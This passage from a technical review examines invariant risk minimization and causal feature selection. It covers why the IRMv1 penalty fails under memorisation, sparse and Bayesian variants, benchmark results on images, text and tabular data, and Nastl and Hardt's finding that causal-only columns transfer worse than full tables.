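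The logistic loss never reaches exactly zero, but it gets close enough to make the IRMv1 penalty very small. If every training example has a score of 10 on the correct side, the loss is 0.000045 and the derivative in the penalty is about −0.00045. The derivative's square is $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so even the weight of 91,257 used for Colored MNIST gives a weighted penalty of only 0.019. At a score of 20, the weighted penalty is about $10^{-10}$.

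A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong, so a network can fit every label only by memorising. It can predict most labels from colour and memorise the exceptions using details of the handwriting. Such a network then classifies new images by colour, because it has memorised none of them.

Lin and colleagues observed this in networks trained with ERM, where they computed the IRM penalty but did not train on it. They also measured the share of test images for which changing the colour could change the predicted label. The penalty rose as the networks learned colour and fell to almost zero as they memorised the data, but 60% to 70% of the predictions still depended on colour. The penalty fell sooner with wider networks and fewer training images. When they trained networks with IRMv1, V-REx and a third invariance method, the penalties also vanished, and 20% to 40% of predictions still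 depended on colour. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also reports IRMv1 penalties near zero for predictors that are not invariant.

The accuracy of IRMv1 in the environment with reversed colours therefore depends heavily on the number of training images:

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
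| V-REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
| ERM without the misleading colour | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

The last row shows that 5,000 images are enough to learn shape reasonably well, so the collapse of IRMv1 cannot be due to too little information about shape.

Ordinary remedies for overfitting raised the accuracy of IRMv1 only to about chance, which is 50% with two classes. With 10,000 images, a tenfold increase in weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved accuracy from 36% to 50%, and stopping early added another point. A hundredfold increase in weight decay left the network at chance on the training data too.

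Bayesian IRM, the group's own method, replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers that fit the features well. It estimates one distribution from each environment and one from the pooled data, then penalises features for which an environment's own distribution predicts that environment's labels better than the pooled distribution does. A single classifier that fits the sample closely can mask a difference between environments, but averaging the penalty over many plausible classifiers makes this less likely. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for small networks and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network.

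Memorising does not cause all of the deterioration. In a linear problem with four inputs, IRMv1's test error rose from 2.2 with 5,000 examples to 13.8 with 500, while a model without the misleading inputs had an error of about 1. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting too, but four weights cannot memorise 500 noisy examples. Chance differences between the two samples, which also disrupted IRMv1 in the two-bit model, are a more likely cause.

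The penalty vanishes only on the images the network has memorised. On new images from the same environments, the network makes confident mistakes, so the derivative is not close to zero. Computing the penalty on held-out images could reveal this problem, but the penalty would also increase if the network were equally overconfident in every environment.

### Narrower and sparser networks

Large networks are easier to train than small ones, but they also memorise more easily. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls this a basic contradiction in IRM and proves a version of it for linear models. If the input features outnumber the training examples, a model that uses all the features can fit the data exactly, so its IRMv1 objective is zero and no invariant predictor can score lower. If the environmental and pure-noise features alone outnumber the examples,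 the model can reach zero without using any invariant feature. With 500 examples in each of two environments, 1,001 such features are enough.

When Zhou and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 160 to 640 units on Colored MNIST, IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 68.5% to 60.2% with 50,000 images and by 27 percentage points with 20,000. ERM's accuracy rose slightly with width but stayed far below chance.

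The proposed remedy, sparse IRM, gives each weight in the representation an on–off switch and limits how many can be on. It learns the switches and the weights together, applying both the penalty and the limit throughout training. Pruning a network after ordinary training is riskier because the network may already rely on environmental features, so pruning may discard the invariant ones.

They also trained ResNet-18 on two harder problems. Colored Object places cut-out objects on coloured backgrounds, and CIFAR-MNIST pairs a photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit. The misleading feature (the background colour or the digit) agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

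| Method | Colored Object | CIFAR-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| Sparse ERM | 54.4% | 40.1% |
| IRMv1 | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| Sparse IRM | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| ERM without the misleading feature | 87.9% | 83.7% |

Zhou and colleagues explain their results by saying that a small subnetwork has no room for all the environmental and random features, so it must rely mainly on the invariant ones. In the sparse ERM row, however, sparsity without the penalty barely reduced reliance on colour, a simple feature that fits easily into a small network. The size limit probably helps more by preventing memorisation, which lets the penalty work.

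The sparse IRM paper also states a theorem that, in the linear case, the method finds the invariant features with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The theorem assumes that the sparsity limit equals the true number of invariant features. In 2025, *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* described its own finite-sample analysis of the method as the "first correct" one. This implies that the original proof was flawed, though the experiments do not depend on it.

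The same concern has influenced at least one application. *RELand* (2023), which estimates landmine risk, uses IRM with a deliberately compact model instead of pruning a deep one.

### When the penalty works against learning

Even a network that cannot memorise its data may be hard to train with a strong penalty. Suppose that a network for Colored MNIST outputs $\beta$ times the shape feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label 75% of the time. With half the squared error as the loss, the penalty in each environment is

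$$\lambda\left(\beta^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero both at $\beta = 0$ and at the invariant predictor, here $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, as in the earlier single-coefficient model. It peaks between them at $\beta = \tfrac{1}{4}$. With $\lambda = 91{,}257$, the weighted penalty is about 356 at its peak, whereas moving from zero to the invariant predictor reduces the risk by only 0.125. If the full penalty applies from the start, gradient descent that begins near zero stops at $\beta \approx 0.00001$.

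This is one reason to train without a strong penalty at first. The original experiment did so, and Ahuja and colleagues reused its 190-step delay when they compared ERM and IRM. The delay has to be long enough for the network to learn useful features but too short for it to memorise the data, and no theory predicts the right length. Ahuja and colleagues also trained IRM for 1,000 steps but ERM for 100 passes through the data, because ERM learned more slowly at the same learning rate. ERM and IRM therefore differed in training time as well as objective.

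*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) studies the conflict between risk and penalty in general. A network is on the *Pareto front* if no other network has a lower value of one without a higher value of the other. IRMv1 combines the two in a weighted sum, which may be unable to reach some networks on the front. Take three networks with invented values:

| Network | Risk | Penalty | Weighted sum |
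|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | $2 + 10\lambda$ |
| B | 7 | 6 | $7 + 6\lambda$ |
| C | 10 | 0 | $10$ |

B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.25, and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5. So no weight selects B, even though neither A nor C is better on both counts. A user who wanted a compromise like B would see training jump from A to C as the weight increased.

According to the same paper, the invariant predictor can also be missing from the front. In the two-bit model with 10% label noise, for example, the predictor that exploits the weakness of the scalar test has zero penalty and a lower training risk than the invariant predictor, so trading off only those two quantities gives no reason to prefer the invariant one.

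Some researchers therefore choose another penalty. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, describe IRM's loss as hard to optimise for nonlinear classifiers and add an information bottleneck. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RMBRec*, build a shopping recommender whose environments are types of behaviour, such as viewing a product, adding it to a cart and buying it. They penalise the variance of the risks, as V-REx does, because they consider this more stable to optimise than IRMv1. But this penalty has a known weakness when noise differs between environments, and they describe views as noisy and purchases as reliable. The recommender reportedly beats its competitors on three datasets, but this is not evidence that its penalty finds causes.

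### Choosing settings without the test environment

A user has to choose the penalty weight, the delay, the network's width and when to stop training. The usual method is to try several values and keep those that do best on held-out data, but held-out data from the training environments contain the same misleading correlations. Holding out a whole environment helps only if its correlations differ enough from the others. In Colored MNIST, a model that used colour would still score higher than one that used shape in a third environment where colour was right 85% of the time.

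This is why IRM did no better than ERM on the environment with reversed colours when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using the training environments. Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no principled way to choose $\lambda$ was known.

The size of the penalty is also an unreliable guide, because a network that generalises poorly can have a small penalty. In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis compared several versions of Bayesian IRM on Colored MNIST over the last 50 training epochs. The versions reached similar training penalties but differed noticeably in the test environment.

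One can also restrict the candidate values of $\lambda$ before validation. Ahuja and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on held-out data from the training environments, but tried only values from 10,000 to 100,000, which excluded weak penalties and so most networks that behave like ERM. This requires a prior belief that the training data contain a misleading correlation, and that belief cannot come from the validation accuracy.

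### When nobody recorded the environments

All these penalties also require a label showing which environment each example came from. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, point out that people often build modern datasets by merging data from several sources without recording the sources, which makes many invariance methods unusable. Their method tries to infer the environments and the invariant relation together.

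The pooled data cannot determine which feature is invariant without further assumptions. In Colored MNIST's pooled training set, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape agrees 75% of the time. One can split this set into halves where colour agrees 90% and 80% of the time and shape agrees 75% in both, or into halves where shape agrees 80% and 70% of the time and colour agrees 85% in both. If the errors in shape and colour are independent, both splits produce the same pooled distribution, yet IRM would keep shape under the first and colour under the second.

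One way to choose environments is to train an ERM model first and look for the division of the data across which its reliability varies most. This works in Colored MNIST because ERM relies on colour. If the labels had only 5% noise, ERM would rely mainly on shape, and the same procedure would produce environments in which shape looked unstable. Another way is to use extra information, such as when or where each example was recorded. ZIN (2022) can provably infer the environments from such information, but the user has to know that the information is related to the changes that matter.

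Recorded environments can also be unsuitable. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, found that IRM can degrade dramatically when the environment strongly influences both the label and the misleading feature. The camera logos that differ between countries are an extreme case. If cows are also more common in one country, its logo predicts "cow", and IRM does not penalise using the logo because the countries share no logo. The original Colored MNIST avoids this problem because both colours and both labels are common in each environment. Guo and colleagues add a second penalty, which requires examples with the same label to have similar features in every environment. This penalty discourages using the logo because photos of cows have a different logo in each country.

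### Results on images

About a year after the first IRM paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many methods on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets with a common procedure for tuning and selecting models. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) summarise the outcome by saying that, under a rigorous protocol, plain ERM "can perform competitively against most elaborate alternatives". The networks are now old, but because of this result, a new method has to beat an ERM model tuned with equal care.

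More recently, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) tested IRM as a baseline for their own method in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Besides Colored MNIST, the test datasets were Waterbirds, which pairs land birds and water birds with misleading backgrounds, and Spawrious, a set of synthetic pictures of dog breeds whose usual backgrounds change at test time. The worst-group figures give the accuracy on the combination of label and misleading feature where the model does worst.

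| Test | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, average | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0% | 25.1% | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 23.7% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0% | 84.1% | 93.0% | 86.2% |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 35.2% |

The large gain on Waterbirds may not be due entirely to IRM. Medina and colleagues drew training examples at random for ERM but equally from each environment for IRM, which changes how often the network is trained on the rarer combinations. Three methods that match feature distributions, trained with the same balanced sampling as IRM, had average accuracies between 90% and 91%. ERM's results also varied widely between runs. Comparing IRM with ERM under the same sampling would show how much the penalty adds.

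On the hard version of Spawrious, IRM was 13 points below ERM on average and 20 points below it on the worst group. The three matching methods were within a point of ERM on average, so the sampling is unlikely to be the cause, and the penalty itself seems to have lowered accuracy. IRM did worse even though Medina and colleagues selected models by a combination of average and worst-group accuracy. That requires validation data with labels for the misleading feature, and IRM is supposed to work without such labels.

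### Results on text

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested whether IRM's success on artificial problems carries over to realistic ones. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task often use shortcuts, such as treating negation words as a sign of contradiction. The experiments began with artificial data and an artificial bias, then used natural data with an artificial bias, and finally natural data with a natural bias. In the naturalistic settings, IRM's improvement over ERM was rather small and depended on the random seed, the dataset size, and how common and how strong the bias was.

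*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports that IRM's benefit in that work depended largely on the environments. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but more when the researchers constructed them to differ in a known bias. The paper's review of earlier work also reports that IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* itself reports much better results for IRMv1, in a setting chosen to isolate the training objective. The experiments froze DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers it computes for each text. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, what topic a news article covers, and whether a film description is for a thriller or a romance.

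They created misleading features in all three of the ways described earlier: as an effect of the label, through a hidden common cause, and by selecting examples. In the label case, for instance, the label determines an inserted word, such as "moon" or "sun", which agrees with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment. The table shows the percentage points that IRMv1 lost on familiar data, compared with ERM, and the points it gained when the link reversed:

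| Source of the misleading feature | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | −5.6, +55.5 | −4.1, +38.1 | −2.2, +58.1 |
| Hidden common cause | −3.6, +13.7 | −11.7, +45.5 | −2.2, +6.9 |
| Selection | −5.5, +17.7 | −4.5, +8.0 | −7.8, +49.2 |

IRMv1 was more accurate in all nine tests with a reversed link, but less accurate in all nine on familiar data. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the link reverses. For film genres with a label-generated word, IRMv1 is more accurate overall if more than about 4% of future texts come from the reversed environment. For news topics with selection, the threshold is 36%.

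The choice of penalty weight makes these results less convincing. The paper compares four weights by their accuracy in the test environment, which a real user would not know. It reports that every weight consistently beat ERM, but its table of search results contradicts this. In all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise with a hidden common cause, ERM beat IRMv1 at every weight. The paper does not explain why its main results for that case favour IRMv1.

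A second experiment used the correlation between gender and profession that already existed in online biographies. For each of ten pairs of professions, the biographies were resampled so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test set. Average test accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose only from 8% to 47%, still below chance, and for disc jockeys and paralegals the gain was smaller than its standard deviation. Constructing the environments required gender labels, which could also be used to balance the training data directly. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can remove a known correlation, but not that it is the best way to do so.

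The weakest result came from the most realistic case, in which the names of two actors were added to film reviews, one usually to positive reviews and the other to negative ones. Such names may carry genuine information, because a language model already associates them with other things. With a penalty weight of 100, accuracy rose from 57% to 67% on reviews with the misleading name but fell from 76% to 72% on unaltered reviews. Over all test conditions, ERM scored 73.9%, IRMv1 with a weight of 10 scored 74.5%, and IRMv1 with a weight of 100 scored 70.4%.

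The classes were also equally common in every environment, so the results do not cover changes in label frequency, which are common. Suppose a word is four times as frequent in thrillers as in romances. If the two genres are equally common, a description that contains the word has an 80% chance of being a thriller. If only one film in ten is a thriller, the chance falls to 31%, even though the word is as frequent in thrillers as before. IRM would therefore discard the word as unstable.

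### Does only the last layer have to change?

A competing explanation is that ordinary training already learns the invariant features but combines them badly in the last layer. If so, training the whole network with an invariance penalty is unnecessary.

The text experiments support this diagnosis. DistilBERT's training used no invariance penalty, yet a linear classifier on its frozen features reached 64% to 84% accuracy in the nine tests with a reversed link, so the network already had the features needed for that accuracy. Freezing the network also prevents most of the overfitting described above, because 768 weights per class cannot memorise tens of thousands of noisy labels. Overfitting could return with fewer than 768 examples.

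Training with IRMv1 can reduce the influence of an environmental feature on a network's predictions without removing that feature from its representations. Zhou and colleagues trained a wide network with IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, then trained a new small network to predict colour from its features. The small network was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for features from sparse IRM.

If the last layer is the problem, one can retrain it on data in which the misleading link is absent. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, trains a network normally and then refits its last layer on a balanced subset. Medina and colleagues note that such two-stage methods require group labels, which IRM does not. If only environment labels are available, one can apply the penalty to the last layer alone, as in the DistilBERT experiment.

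Retraining cannot help if the features are missing. Dranker and colleagues concluded that in naturalistic settings it was difficult to get a model to learn complex features in place of the bias. A frozen general-purpose encoder probably supplies the features for classifying news articles by topic more readily than those for inference between two sentences, because topic depends largely on vocabulary, while inference depends on how the sentences relate. The diagnosis may therefore be right for some tasks and wrong for others.

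### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of change?

Defenders of IRM can reply that it targets *correlation shift*, in which the link between a feature and the label changes, whereas many benchmarks test *diversity shift*, in which new kinds of input appear. In a typical domain-generalisation task, a model is trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches and tested on paintings. Dogs look different in paintings, but no feature that indicated "dog" in training now indicates "cat". An invariance penalty has no misleading link to remove there, so a tie with ERM is weak evidence of how well it removes such links.

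A benchmark suited to IRM should show a trade-off, in which some model loses accuracy in the training environments but gains it in the new one. The nine text tests and Colored MNIST show this trade-off. If the models that do best in training also do best in the new environment, ERM already favours the right models, and a penalty can only reduce accuracy there.

This reply explains only some of the negative results. IRM did much worse than ERM on the hard Spawrious task, even though that task involves backgrounds whose link to the label changes. The reply also narrows the claim for IRM considerably. The method's clearest successes come from data in which researchers made a known link vary between environments and then reversed it. A user with data from three hospitals usually doesn't know whether the differences between them reveal such a link, or whether the link will reverse at a fourth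 hospital.

Evidence about large pretrained models is scarce. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write that nobody has thoroughly studied how such models handle correlation and diversity shift, and that few methods beat ERM even with plenty of training data. The 2026 experiments described here used a frozen text encoder and a 50-layer image network, both small by current standards. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* leaves fully fine-tuned language models to future work and warns that their extra capacity may let them satisfy the penalty without generalising better.

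## Do models limited to causal features transfer better in practice?

An invariance penalty can perform poorly because training goes wrong, even if the idea behind it is right. With tabular data, researchers can test the idea more directly by selecting the causal columns by hand and training ordinary models on those alone. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. On every task, models trained on the full table transferred to a new environment at least as well as models trained only on the causal columns.

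### Sorting the columns

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with natural differences between environments. Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns using published research, government sources and, for intensive-care data, a medical practitioner's advice. They call a column *causal* if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The *arguably causal* set also includes columns that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and columns that plausibly affect the label. In five tasks they also identified *anti-causal* columns, which are effects of the label.

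For diabetes, the causal columns are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

The table below describes four of the tasks. The accuracies are approximate ranges from Nastl and Hardt's plots, which cover the best models on each set of columns and a rule that always predicts the more common label.

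| Task | New environment | Columns: all, arguably causal, causal | Accuracy, familiar environments | Accuracy, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | People of a different race | 25, 17, 4 | 87–88% | 82–84% |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26, 21, 11 | about 97% | 95–96% |
| Income | New England | 23, 15, 4 | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Hospital mortality | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491, 1,445, 5 | 90–96% | 87–89% |

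For diabetes and unemployment, then, the choice of columns makes a difference of about one percentage point. For income it matters much more.

### The comparison

For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, several kinds of neural network and methods for robust optimisation. They also ran IRM, risk extrapolation, IRM with an information bottleneck and two other causal methods on the eight tasks that had at least two training environments with enough data. They used 80% of the data from the familiar environments for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They ran 50 trials of each method with different settings and chose among them by accuracy on the validation data, without using the new environment. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

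Models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments on all 16 tasks, counting differences within the error bars as ties. By the same standard, models using the arguably causal features did better than those using only the causal features. On seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

In seven tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less between environments with the full table than with the causal columns. The causal columns had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common label. That smaller drop is not evidence of better transfer, because the accuracy of such a model changes only with the frequency of that label. If 90% of patients survive in one environment and 88% in another, it loses two percentage points, however much the relation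 between the columns and survival has changed.

The most surprising result was that adding the anti-causal columns to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. Used alone, the anti-causal columns did no better than a constant guess in familiar environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

None of the specialised causal methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. In three of the eight tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a standard model trained on one of the two causal feature sets. Nastl and Hardt suggest that IRM may have found similar features, or that both models may predict poorly.

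Automatic searches for causes did not help. ICP could be run on six tasks but returned causal parents for only one. Sample size may be part of the reason, since large samples can expose slight violations of ICP's assumptions, and the validation set for income has 121,154 rows. Two older algorithms, which use tests of conditional independence to search for a causal graph, returned high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although it is more plausibly an effect.

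### Why the full table might win

The theory requires data on all of the label's causes, which surveys rarely include, and a non-causal column can then stand in for a missing cause. Suppose that $Y = X + U + N$, where the table contains $X$ but not $U$. The three variables on the right are independent with variance 1, and $N$ has mean zero. The table also contains $P = U + M$, where $M is independent noise with mean zero and variance 0.25$. $P$ does not cause the label, but it carries information about $U$. The mean of $U$ is zero in training and 3 in a new environment. Regression on $X$ alone has a squared error of 2 in training and 11 in the new environment. Adding $P$ reduces these errors to 1.2 and 1.56, so the non-causal column improves accuracy in both environments and makes the drop between them much smaller.

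Discarding features that the label causes (anti-causal features) also loses information, and has no benefit if their relationship to the label is stable across domains. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, the improvement from including them supports this explanation.

The environments may also differ too little for causal features to give an advantage, since a non-causal feature can remain useful when its link to the label changes only within limits. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features performed better only after a strong shift. Each of their real tasks tests models in only one new environment or one new group of environments, so the results cannot show which predictor has the lowest out-of-distribution risk.

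Some of the splits create a different problem. The hypertension task trains on people who are not overweight and tests on people who are, and weight is arguably a cause of hypertension. If the table includes weight, the test cases lie outside the training support, where even a correct list of causes is not enough. If the table omits it, an arguable cause is missing. The hospital task has a similar problem because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 or over, and age is one of the causal columns.

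Nastl and Hardt also offer a simpler explanation. If every environment is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one is the best in all of them, so one should approximate it as well as possible using every column. This holds under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the inputs, but fails if they also depend on the label. For example, suppose 60% of the labels for certain inputs are positive. If negative examples count double in a new environment, 57% of the labels for those inputs are negative there, so the best prediction changes from positive to negative.

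### What the checks rule out

The sorting relies on judgement, so some columns are probably in the wrong set. To see whether this matters, Nastl and Hardt removed the causal columns one at a time, and separately added single columns to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the columns in each of 14 tasks and trained four of the best models on each subset. Including some smaller tests, they trained about 460,000 further models.

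With one exception, no reduced set of causal columns or random subset did significantly better than the full table in the new environment. Adding a column to the arguably causal set either improved accuracy in the new environment or left it similar. The results also held for balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, so a model can't score well just by predicting the more common label.

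These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced column explains the findings. They are less informative about several mistakes at once, because 500 subsets are a tiny sample of those possible (about eight million for the income task alone). They also cannot test the effect of unrecorded causes, which are missing from every subset.

The exception is ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student at a new school will answer a question correctly. Every subset of features that outperformed the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools. Nastl and Hardt regard this feature as one of the clearest causes in the study, so the one case where removing a feature helped does not support keeping only causal features.

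### Causal columns with unstable relations

The equation that determines the label may also change between environments. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists would expect this. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. A model fitted in one state using only class size would then predict the wrong effect in the other, even though class size is a cause in both.

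Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) focus on this point in their reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined the three tasks in which models using the full table had the largest advantage, which were income, public health coverage and voting. The original study's appendix contains plots of each column's concept shift, the change in its relation to the label between environments. Many of the supposedly causal columns changed the most, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulties with sight in the coverage task. Many non-causal columns changed little or not at all.

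Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the sorting was wrong or unrecorded variables influence both the columns and the label. A single parent can also look unstable because another parent changes, since only the full set of parents has to have a stable relation to the label. For example, if older workers in one region have less schooling than those elsewhere, age will predict income differently there, even if the joint effect of age and schooling is the same everywhere. Plotting each column separately is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

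On any of these readings, limiting a model to such columns does not give it the stable relation the theory requires. The study therefore tests whether the assumptions hold in ordinary survey and hospital data more than it tests the theory. Nastl and Hardt had said much the same. They question how realistic the assumptions are, without disputing the mathematics, and ask the theory's proponents for real datasets on which causal methods succeed. The reply explains the result in three tasks but does not supply such a dataset.

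It does include a synthetic experiment, in which the label is

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is a list of features described as non-causal, and $s$ is 1 in training. A linear regression on all the features did better than one on $x$ alone when $s$ was also 1 in the test data, but worse when $s$ was $-1$.

One can work out where the advantage changes hands. Suppose that all the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1, that the noise also has variance 1, and that training data are unlimited. The two squared errors are then

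$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2\|b\|^2, \qquad x \text{ alone: } 1 + s^2\|b\|^2.$$

The full model is better whenever $s$ is above $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the link to $r$ can lose almost half its strength before dropping $r$ would have helped. If the link reverses completely and $\|b\|^2 = 1$, the error is 5 for the full model and 2 for the model without $r$.

This experiment supports choosing features by the stability of their relation to the label, whatever their causal role. In the equation as written, $r$ helps to determine $y$, so if this were a structural equation, $r$ would be a cause whose effect changes. If $a$ changed sign instead, the same calculation would favour dropping $x$.

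Machlanski and colleagues add that a true cause may be measured too noisily to be much use for prediction, while an effect may give a much clearer signal.

### Hidden causes and predictive information

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues blame hidden common causes of the inputs and the label in *When Shift Happens* (2025), a paper accepted for ICLR 2026. For example, a state's economic policy might influence both household income and who receives food stamps. A change in the distribution of such a hidden cause can alter the relation between the inputs and the label.

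They measure a model's success by the mutual information between its prediction $\hat{Y}$ and the label. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in recording the other. With $\Phi$ for the learned features and $E$ for the environment, they split it as follows:

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(\Phi;Y \mid E) - I(\Phi;Y \mid \hat{Y}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[I(\Phi;E) - I(\Phi;E \mid Y) + I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \Phi)\right].$$

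The first term, *conditional informativeness*, is the information the features carry about the label within an environment. The second, the *residual*, is the information in the features that the prediction does not use. The last term in the bracket, concept shift, is the information the environment adds about the label once the features are known.

This equation is an identity, so it holds for any data. *When Shift Happens* also claims that, with a hidden common cause, the bracketed term is zero if the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. If so, one should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one. But the argument for the claim depends on which paths in the causal graph are open, and knowing that a path is open does not tell us how much information flows along it.

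A small example contradicts the claim. Let the environment be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden cause equal it. The input copies the hidden cause 90% of the time. The label equals the input when the input matches the hidden cause, and is otherwise 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input contains 0.71 bits of information about the label overall but only 0.19 within an environment. A model that predicts the input leaves no residual, so the simplified formula gives 0.19 bits instead of the true 0.71.

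A method that learns a separate relation for each environment also needs a way to choose which one to use in a new environment. The preprint cites a method that trains a specialist model for each value of the hidden cause, but this works only if the values in the new environment occurred in training.

The experiments used eight TableShift tasks and the same three nested sets of columns. These are the average accuracies, where XGBoost is a tree ensemble, the plain network is trained by ERM, and Group DRO minimises the risk of the worst group:

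| Method | Familiar: causal, arguably causal, all | New: causal, arguably causal, all |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2%, 84.8%, 85.2% | 69.9%, 76.7%, 77.0% |
| Plain network | 80.5%, 81.9%, 83.6% | 69.7%, 73.8%, 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9%, 83.8%, 78.4% | 69.6%, 73.5%, 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9%, 68.2%, 71.2% | 61.2%, 63.0%, 64.9% |
| V-REx | 54.4%, 62.3%, 59.7% | 56.6%, 63.5%, 63.1% |

In the new environments, every method did worst when it used only the causal features, which agrees with the earlier study. But the plain network, Group DRO and V-REx did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features.

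IRM and V-REx were far less accurate than the plain network even in familiar environments. This may be partly because the scores are averages over five random choices of settings, which lowers the scores of methods that depend heavily on the penalty weight. Conference slides by Reddy and colleagues, which don't name the data, show an even wider gap in new environments, with a plain network at 80.9% and IRM at 65.5%. Nastl and Hardt tuned each method, so their study is the fairer test of IRM.

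To find out which terms matter, Reddy and colleagues use a *sign consistency* score, which measures how often a term moves in its helpful direction when accuracy improves as they enlarge the set of columns. Concept shift scored between 0.89 and 0.94 for all five methods, so better accuracy usually went with a more stable relation between features and label. Conditional informativeness scored 0.89 for XGBoost, 0.75 for the plain network, 0.78 for IRM and 0.64 for V-REx. IRM scored higher than the plain network despite being much less accurate, so the score cannot explain the differences between methods. The residual scored only 0.17 to 0.44, meaning it usually moved in the unhelpful direction when accuracy improved.

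*When Shift Happens* reports an estimated concept shift of about 2 for seven of its eight datasets, but a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so no other variable can reveal two bits about it. The estimates may still rise and fall with the true values, which is all that sign consistency requires, but their sizes are not meaningful.

In synthetic data, adding columns that carry information about a hidden cause, like $P$ in the example above, reduced both prediction error and concept shift. This works if the link between the column and the hidden cause is stable. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, adding colour to shape creates a concept shift.

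### Checking stability before dropping a column

These studies suggest deciding whether to keep a column by checking whether its relation to the label, given the other columns in the model, is the same across the available environments. One way is to leave out each training environment in turn, fit the model to the others with and without the column, and compare the errors in the environment left out. A column that repeatedly raises the error is a candidate for removal even if it is a cause of the label, as the skill column in ASSISTments may be, while one that repeatedly lowers it is worth keeping even if it is an effect of the label.

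The test needs labelled data from several environments, which half of the 16 tasks lacked. It also detects only changes that have already happened. Nastl and Hardt describe a case where this matters: a 1990s model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was meant to find low-risk patients who could be treated at home, and its data came from 78 hospitals in 23 American states. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care.

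If all 78 hospitals followed that policy, the link between asthma and survival would be stable across them, but it would break as soon as doctors used the model to send asthma patients home. Keeping only causal features might not help either, since asthma does affect the risk of death. The data leave out treatment, and one has to know how the hospitals made their decisions to notice this.
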